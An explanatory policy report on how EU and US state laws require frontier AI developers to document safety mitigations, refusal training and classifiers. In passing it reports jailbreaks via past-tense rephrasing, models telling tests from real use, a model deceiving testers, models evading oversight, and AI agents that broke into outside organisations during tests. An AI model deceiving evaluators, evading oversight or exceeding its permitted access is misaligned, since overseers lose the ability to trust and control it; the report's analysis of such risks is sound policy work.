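# What mandated disclosures reveal about AI developers' safety methods

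## Why safety methods are hard to see, and what the new laws ask for

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, called developers, take measures to keep those models from causing harm. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that screens what users type and what the model replies, and limit which employees can copy the model's files. Developers describe many of these measures in public but keep most of the engineering secret. Since August 2025 they have also had legal duties to write some of it down. The European Union and California already require developers of the most capable models to document how they handle the gravest risks, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027. Developers publish some of these documents on their websites and send others only to a public authority. Government institutes in the United States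 and the United Kingdom also test models before release, by agreement with the developers.

### Why outsiders cannot tell

A developer builds a model in stages. It first trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, it shows the network examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which scores the network's outputs with a reward and adjusts the network towards outputs that score well. The developer can do safety work at any stage. It can delete dangerous material from the text, write example refusals, design the reward so that harmful answers score badly, and draw up internal rules on what counts as harmful.

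The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. Some of the reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property, competitive position and the security of the model itself. Secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed work.

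It is hard to learn how a developer made a model safe by studying the finished model. Training produces billions or trillions of numbers, called parameters or weights, but no record of the data or rewards that set them. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability techniques, which try to explain a model's inner workings, need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when used badly. For most leading models, outsiders do not have the weights and can only use the model through a chat window or a paid connection.

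When a user asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and gets no useful answer, the developer may have filtered the relevant papers out of the training data, so the model never learned the information. It may have trained the model to refuse. Or a separate program may have blocked the reply. The user sees much the same thing in each case.

Patient probing can narrow down which safety methods a developer used. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. If a model answers correctly after a trick like that, it already had the knowledge, so data filtering cannot have stopped it from answering before. But probing cannot reveal how many refusal examples the developer used, who wrote them or what reward it attached to them. Probing is also becoming less dependable, because models now more often distinguish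 a test from real use.

Outsiders cannot afford to test a guess about a frontier developer's method by training a model at the same scale and comparing the results. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Researchers can afford replications on small models, and open models have made them easier. Those experiments show what a method does at small scale, but not whether any company uses it.

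### Who needs to know

Researchers who invent safety techniques often cannot find out whether anyone adopted them. For example, recent research has shown that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But only the developer of a frontier model can say whether it filters the training data, what filter it uses, and how much the filtering reduces the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. If the technique never appears in a released model, its inventors cannot tell whether it failed at scale, cost too much or was never tried, so they do not know what to fix.

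Regulators need the information to decide whether a measure that held for one model will hold for the next, and whether two companies that describe their measures in the same words have done the same thing. Courts may need it too. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms are difficult to trace to specific design choices, especially since full information about companies' risk management is not public.

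Other developers are the least obvious audience for disclosures, but they may have the most to gain. A company that finds a cheap way to make refusals hold up under attack has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and its rivals keep repeating mistakes it has already made. The American state laws require large developers to describe how they build "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety plans, but companies can't easily form a consensus when they don't know what the others do. However, a detailed account of a screening system also helps people who want to get around it.

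### Mitigations, safeguards and safety methods

A mitigation is any measure a developer takes to lower a risk from its model, whether in training, around the deployed model or inside the company. A safeguard is a mitigation that acts on the model in use. A safety method is how the developer built a mitigation: the data, the training procedure, the settings and its place in the pipeline.

A developer might fear that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. To reduce this risk, the developer can train the model to refuse such requests. It can also run classifiers, programs that sort text into harmless and suspect, on what users send and what the model writes. The trained refusals and the classifiers are both mitigations and safeguards. Keeping the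 model's weights on a locked-down network is a mitigation but not a safeguard, because it protects the weights without changing the model's answers.

A phrase like "refusal training and classifiers" leaves out the safety method itself. For refusal training, the method includes how many examples the developer used, whether people or another model wrote them, what reward the developer set, and whether the training happened early or late in post-training. For classifiers, it includes their training data, the score at which they block a message, and what happens to the user afterwards. Two developers can truthfully use the same phrase even if one has built a much stronger system than the other.

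### Four questions for any disclosure

The documents that the new rules produce differ a great deal in length and purpose. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Which mitigation did the developer use?
2. How did the developer build it?
3. What evidence is there that it works?
4. Who can read the document?

A developer's report might include only one sentence on biological weapons, stating that the model refuses requests for help and that classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. A reader would learn which mitigations exist but not how the developer built them.

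Evidence that safety methods work would include, for example, the refusal rate on a stated set of test requests, the number of hours hired attackers spent trying to break the system and how often they succeeded, and the share of harmless biology questions that classifiers block by mistake. Even a high score for the whole system does not show that any single method contributed to it. To show that, the developer would have to run the same tests without the method. Bengio and colleagues also say that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

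Who may read a file matters as much as what it contains. A file could fully describe the mitigation, the method and the test results and still be useless to a university researcher if only a few officials may open it.

### Public reports, confidential filings and voluntary arrangements

A public report is a document that the law requires a developer to publish, usually on its own website. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, shows that the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

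By default, confidential filings go only to a public authority. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives two kinds: reports of critical safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual digest of the incident reports with the names removed.

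A voluntary arrangement rests on agreement alone. A developer that lets a government institute test its model has chosen to, and it can stop.

A system card, a developer's own report on a model's abilities, risks and tests, can be partly mandatory and partly voluntary. System cards began as voluntary publications, but SB 53 now requires a transparency report with each new frontier model and lets developers provide it in a system card. A card may therefore contain a few required items alongside long voluntary chapters, which the developer could drop next year without breaking the law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not the developer had to make them, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

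The EU combines binding and voluntary rules in another way. Its AI Act imposes duties, and its Code of Practice of July 2025 is an optional way to meet them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance by other appropriate means. A company that declines to sign the code must still meet the Act's duties.

### The regimes side by side

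Before 2025, disclosure was mostly voluntary. Developers published system cards and made their own commitments about dangerous capabilities. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the later SB 53. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). By then, the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide variety of tasks, had been in effect for eight weeks. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, but the California legislature found that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding. Illinois followed with its own law on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins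 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

In the table, CAISI is the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, and UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

| Regime | Who is covered | What they owe | To whom | From when | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with further duties for models with "systemic risk" (the most capable) | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, risk assessment and mitigation | AI Office; companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026; older models by 2 August 2027 | Binding |
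| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign | For systemic-risk models, a safety framework and a Model Report on risks and mitigations | AI Office; public summaries in some cases | July 2025 | Voluntary, as a route to meeting the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency report; incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Public for the first two; Cal OES for the rest | 1 January 2026 | Binding |
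| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same documents, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Binding |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Binding |
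| US testing (CAISI) | Developers that agree | Access to models for tests | CAISI | No date in law | Voluntary |
| UK testing (UK AISI) | Developers that agree | Access to models for tests | UK AISI, which publishes some results | No date in law | Voluntary |

The state rows could still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the federal attempts to override state AI laws. None of the three is a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, may end up leaving stricter state rules in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that one of the bill's two sponsors is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws.

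The state laws require large developers to have a safety framework but leave most of its substance to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the California model as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. Once a company has written its framework, though, it must comply with it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps penalties at $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for a later one, as does New York's law.

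The state laws also cover only catastrophic risk. They define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The laws don't cover a developer's methods for reducing bias or bad medical advice unless the harm reaches that scale.

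Even within catastrophic risk, the state laws require little disclosure about safety methods. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer applies mitigations and judges whether they are adequate, but not the training data or the training procedure. New York's law requires the description to be "in detail", which may lead developers to disclose more, but its list of topics is the same. The EU's standard documentation form has entries for training methodology, design rationale and the sources and curation of data. A developer that has signed the Code fills in the form before it puts a model on the EU market, and the AI Office sees it on request.

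## What EU law makes developers document

The EU's rules come closer than any American law to making developers explain how they built their mitigations. The AI Act states the duties in a few lines, and the Code of Practice expands them into a long list of what signatories agree to document. Most of what they write goes to the AI Office or stays in their own files until the office requests it.

### The duties in the Act

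The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's online edition of the amended Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and the European Commission's *Article 53*, which holds the main documentation duties, carries no such mark. Article 53 applies to every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must:

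1. write technical documentation that covers how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities when they request it;
2. give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products;
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template.

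Only the training summary has to be public. It is more useful to copyright holders than to safety researchers, because Article 53 requires a summary of the content the developer used. That wording does not require a developer that filtered papers on dangerous pathogens out of its data to list what it removed. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, with public weights, are exempt from the duties to prepare technical documentation and to provide information to other companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

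Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, a copy of the text, the developer must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The requirement to document testing does not extend to the next line, on mitigating risks, so the duty to write about mitigations has to come from somewhere else.

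The requirements come mainly from Annex XI, which sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The two articles and the annex cover safety methods in only a few phrases: training techniques, design choices and their rationale, adversarial testing, and adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Refusal training is both, so a developer that teaches its model to refuse has to write something about it. But none of these phrases requires the developer to state how many examples it used, what reward it used, or at what stage it did the training.

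The Commission could require more documentation without new legislation. Article 53 empowers it to amend Annex XI to keep up with "evolving technological developments" through a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers granted by the legislature.

The Omnibus did bring refusal training into EU legislation, but in connection with a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not meant for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as possible safeguards, and treats them as adequate only if they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harm. A developer relying on refusal training would therefore want evidence that it works,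 but the recital does not require any document.

### The documentation form and what other companies receive

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter contains the standard form for the technical documentation, the Model Documentation Form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial edition, signatories give the relevant information to the AI Office on request, and to companies that intend to build on the model. National authorities can get it through the AI Office when they strictly need it for their own supervision.

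Companies that build on a model are entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Annex XII sets the minimum they must receive. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, this includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. On how the model was made, developers must describe the technical means for integrating it, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the data used, "including the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies". The annex does not list training techniques or design rationale.

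Suppose a software company builds a medical assistant on someone else's model. The company can find out where the training data came from and how the developer curated it, but it cannot insist on learning how the developer trained the model to refuse requests, even though its product depends on those refusals. The company might argue that it needs to know, because Article 53 requires developers to provide information that gives "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and a refusal that users can bypass with a simple trick is a limitation. The developer could answer that the same article protects its trade secrets. According to Mondaq, the company could then complain to the AI Office under Article 89, and a well-supported complaint can lead the office to open an inquiry.

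### The Model Report, measure by measure

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The main document it requires is the Model Report, which a signatory writes before putting such a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter's text, which is divided into numbered measures.

Under Measure 7.1, the developer gives a "high-level description" of the model's architecture and abilities and of how it developed the model, "including its training method and data". It also describes the model's different versions and how their mitigations differ. It supplies a specification of intended behaviour, which covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before any user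 input). The list of refusal topics shows what the developer wanted from its refusal training, but the high-level description may cover how the developer did that training in only a sentence.

Measure 7.2 of the Code requires developers to give a "detailed justification" of why the remaining risks are acceptable. The justification must include a safety margin that allows for the chance that someone gets around the mitigations or switches them off. The developer must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail and describe how it made the release decision, including whether governments or outside evaluators had a say. This may be the most useful measure for a regulator. For example, a developer whose case for release rests on classifiers that block questions about biological weapons should have to write that a reliable way past the classifiers would invalidate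 its case.

Measure 7.3 covers both the risk assessment and the mitigations, but is much stricter about the assessment. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must describe the tasks, the scoring, how scores compare with those of humans and other versions of the model, and how it elicited the model, meaning how it drew out the model's full abilities. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks for them. It must also compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

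The developer describes "all safety mitigations implemented", how they fulfil the Code's requirements, and their limitations. Measure 5.1 of the Code requires mitigations to be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". This includes robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training) and to attackers who remove the safety training by fine-tuning. The measure also lists example mitigations, such as filtering training data, screening inputs and outputs, fine-tuning the model to refuse, and limiting early access to vetted users. A developer could copy its own description almost word for word from this list.

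The Code's most specific text on mitigations is its example of a limitation, which is that training on examples of undesirable behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. If a developer catches its model deceiving testers and trains on those cases, the model may deceive less, or it may deceive in ways the tests miss. To discuss that limitation properly, the developer would have to reveal which undesirable behaviour it trained on, which is part of its safety method.

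Measure 7.3 also requires developers to state which attackers their security is meant to keep out and what protects the model from theft. They must give a high-level description of the next six months of development, including any new or materially updated mitigations.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer attaches or links to outside evaluators' available reports, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains why it chose those evaluators. If no independent evaluator took part, the developer must justify that under the Code's exemptions. Measure 7.5 covers developments that change the wider risks. One example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which weakens any mitigation that relies on reading it.

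Measure 7.6 requires developers to update their report when something materially undermines the case for release, such as a serious incident or a large gain in ability from further training. If a change like this is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing it. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model has not changed.

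Under Measure 7.7, a developer must give the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The interim version needs to include only the justification (Measure 7.2) and the wider risk picture (Measure 7.5). It can omit the description of mitigations (Measure 7.3), so the AI Office may not see that description until three weeks after the model's release.

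The developer's own files should contain more detail. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep "a detailed description of the safety mitigations implemented" for at least ten years after release and to provide it on request. Signatories also record their key decisions on risk and their justifications for relying on a particular best practice or a newer technique.

### What the public gets

Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish a summarised version of the Model Report, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A developer can therefore plausibly claim that it need not publish because informing the AI Office is enough to manage the risk, though outside researchers can reply that they cannot find weaknesses in a safety case they have not seen.

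A published summary must describe the assessment results and the safety and security mitigations at a high level. It can omit anything whose disclosure would make the mitigations less effective, as well as sensitive commercial information. A classifier's blocking threshold could fall under the first exception, and a method for producing robust refusals under the second. Unlike California's SB 53, the measure does not require the developer to describe and justify its omissions, so a reader may not know that anything is missing.

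A developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. This is sensible for a small variant of an existing model. But a variant can have new refusal training and classifiers even if it is no riskier overall, and the public would then have no right to be told about them.

### The four questions

The table puts the four questions to the full Model Report, the one the AI Office receives.

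| Question | What the Code requires | What a minimal filing could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Which mitigation? | All safety and security mitigations, and how they differ between versions | Very little; leaving out a mitigation would break the commitment |
| How did the developer build it? | A high-level description of the training method and data; a description of the mitigations and their limits | Number and origin of training examples, rewards, classifier thresholds, the order of training steps, approaches that failed |
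| What evidence is there that it works? | Relevant evaluation results with methods and samples; risk with mitigations compared with the fully elicited model; how mitigations withstand attack | A test of each mitigation on its own; the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block |
| Who can read it? | The AI Office, almost without redactions | Any public version beyond a high-level summary, and sometimes that too |

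How much developers must report about how they build mitigations depends on how the AI Office reads the word "description". The Code requires "a description" of mitigations in the Model Report and "a detailed description" in the files that developers keep. A developer can fairly infer that the Model Report needs less detail. The AI Office could reply that the Code's recitals make the level of detail proportionate to the risk, so one sentence on biological safeguards is not enough for a model that might help someone build a weapon. Both readings are reasonable. The AI Office can get the detailed file under either, but under the developer's reading it has to know what to request.

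That requires people who can read a thin description and spot what is missing. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of this chapter warned that the AI Office had too few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI development. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to file such reports, but said the training threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it. With hundreds of reports to read, the unit is unlikely to press many developers about their reward functions.

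### Signing, signing in part and not signing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it committed to Model Reports but must show by other means that it meets the Act's documentation and copyright duties.

Article 53 requires a company that has not signed the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The company could design its own file, with more or less information about its safety methods than a Model Report. The Commission would have to assess that file individually and would find it harder to compare with the others. Even for companies that sign, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

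In practice, the Code seems to have become the standard for all developers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects them to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

### The first requests for information

The European Commission could not enforce these requirements for the first year. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

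The AI Office's basic tool is Article 91. As Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces it, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The Commission can therefore ask about safety methods that the developer has not chosen to write down. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code.

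Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Future of Life Institute, *Article 101*). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for a repeat breach in New York or Illinois.

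The AI Office sent its first requests within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so at least some had been sent by then.

Mätzler adds that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but developers of general-purpose models must answer requests about their models. Under Article 91, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is "finable on its own".

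Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One, on safety and security, covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, how independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how developers monitor their use after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already held close talks with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

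The other set, which covered training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

Several reports do not distinguish the copyright requests from the safety requests. Borak wrote that more than 30 companies received requests on safety and transparency, cash.ch linked the same number to both copyright and security concerns, and Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies on safety and security. According to Mondaq, the figure refers to the copyright requests and doesn't show how many companies had to explain their safety measures. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) also describes two parallel tracks, which the Commission confirmed at a briefing on 1 September. Mätzler, though, reports that developers of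 models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which suggests that some letters covered both subjects.

Mondaq's list of topics in the safety set does not include how a developer trained its model to be safe. The choice of topics probably reflects the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

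At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen named two recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen described the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These closely match the August safety set, so she was probably naming recipients of the same letters, though the report does not confirm this. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

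On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies and noted that a request does not establish that a company broke the law. The report mentioned no fine. The replies went to the Commission, so the public does not know whether they contain more about mitigations than the documents the AI Office had found inadequate.

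## What US state laws make developers publish and file

In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer. California's SB 53 creates no such power, so outsiders learn mostly what the law requires developers to write. Lawyers' summaries differ on who must write what. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), for example, lists transparency reports among the duties of large developers. The statute, California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires one from every frontier developer, regardless of revenue.

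### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Safety training therefore counts towards the threshold, but the developer doesn't have to publish its share of the total.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Earlier drafts set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions,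 but only the legislature can change them.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Since 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | No later than the model's release |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | No later than the model's release |
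| File summaries of risk from internal use with Cal OES | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |

### What the framework must cover

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics:

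1. building national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into the framework;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
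6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights against tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out all of this;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

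Three of the ten mention mitigations, in the phrases "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", "adequacy of mitigations" and "effectiveness of mitigations". A developer could cover all three by writing that when a model's test scores cross the company's threshold for biological weapons, the company adds refusal training and classifiers, a committee reviews the results before release, and outside experts try to defeat the safeguards. The reader would learn that the company has a process, but the developer would not have to mention what data the classifiers were trained on, how it rewarded refusals, or what score would satisfy the committee.

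In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch" and wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The committee also quoted the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert panel Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The panel wanted the public to see which mitigations developers apply, how these relate to the risks, and the safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) behind decisions. SB 53 requires developers to describe the process but not to provide a safety case.

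The framework covers all of a company's frontier models, so it is a poor source on how any one of them was engineered. It is better for tracking policy, because a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. A company that removed classifiers from its framework would have to explain why, but it could switch to weaker classifiers without changing the framework if it had only promised "classifiers".

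Developers have another reason to write in general terms. They must comply with their own frameworks, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if they don't. A promise to use "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to test every classifier against 1,000 hours of expert attack, so each specific statement about a safety method adds legal risk.

### What the transparency report must cover

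Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these concerns mitigations, unless a terms-of-service ban on certain uses counts as one.

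Large developers must add summaries of four things:

1. their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
4. "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework" for that model.

The provisions on transparency reports do not use the word "mitigation", but the Assembly committee described the large developers' report as including mitigation steps and evaluations of their effectiveness. The fourth item can explain the difference. If a company's framework promises safeguards at a certain level of capability, adding them is a step taken to fulfil the framework, and the report must summarise it. How much the public learns about a particular model's mitigations therefore depends on how much the company promised in its framework, and a developer with a vague framework has few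 steps to report.

The duty also depends on what counts as a substantial modification, which developers decide for themselves and explain under the sixth topic of their frameworks. Suppose a company retrains a released model to refuse more questions about pathogens, or loosens its classifiers because they block too many biology students. Outsiders would want to know about either change, but if the company's criteria count only large gains in ability as substantial, it can make both without a new report.

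SB 53 also encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, so most of what a system card adds about safety methods is voluntary.

### Redactions

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and SB 53 sets up no routine check on that decision. According to the Assembly committee, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of developers' records. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, though the five-year rule means the full text should still exist if the Attorney General sues.

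The duty to explain redactions helps readers when a developer has written a detailed document and then cut part of it. If a company notes that it removed two pages on classifier design to stop attackers from exploiting them, readers at least know that the pages exist. But the duty applies only to information that the developer "redacts", so it does not cover details the developer never wrote for publication. Since the law requires so little detail about how a developer built its mitigations, most of what outsiders are missing will not be marked as redacted.

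### False statements and penalties

The ban on false or misleading statements covers what any frontier developer says about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. For large developers, it also covers what they say about implementing and complying with their frameworks. To address opponents' concerns, legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith.

The exemption probably protects honest mistakes in claims about mitigations. If a developer reports that its classifiers stopped nearly every attack in testing, and an outsider finds a way past them a month later, the statement was still reasonable when the company made it. But if the company's own testers had already found the way past and the report left it out, the statement could well be misleading. Publishing no figure for how well its classifiers work is safer for a company, because it then makes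 no statement that could be false.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or file a required document;
- makes a banned statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- does not follow its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can bring a case. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while amending the bill. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

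SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that released a frontier model without the basic transparency report would break the law but face no fine under it. This makes the report close to voluntary for smaller developers, including start-ups that spend heavily on training before they earn much.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them. A model that writes code for its own developer has access to the company's systems, and it may not yet have the safeguards the developer would add for customers. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for such a model until the developer releases it to third parties. The Assembly committee considered this gap "particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well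 before deployment".

Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. They must do this every three months unless they choose "another reasonable schedule" and notify Cal OES in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule.

The law does not list what a developer's summary of its own assessment must contain, and the developer does not have to attach the assessment. A useful assessment would discuss mitigations, such as software that monitors what the model does on the company's network, since the level of risk depends on them. But the summary could state only that the developer found the risk to be low. The public can read how the developer approaches risk from internal use, because the framework must cover that topic, but cannot read what the developer found.

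An earlier version of the bill would have made more information public. The Assembly committee's analysis lists thirteen ways legislators narrowed the bill after the committee first approved it. Under one change, developers send Cal OES confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models instead of disclosing the assessments publicly. Others dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and simplified the disclosure requirements.

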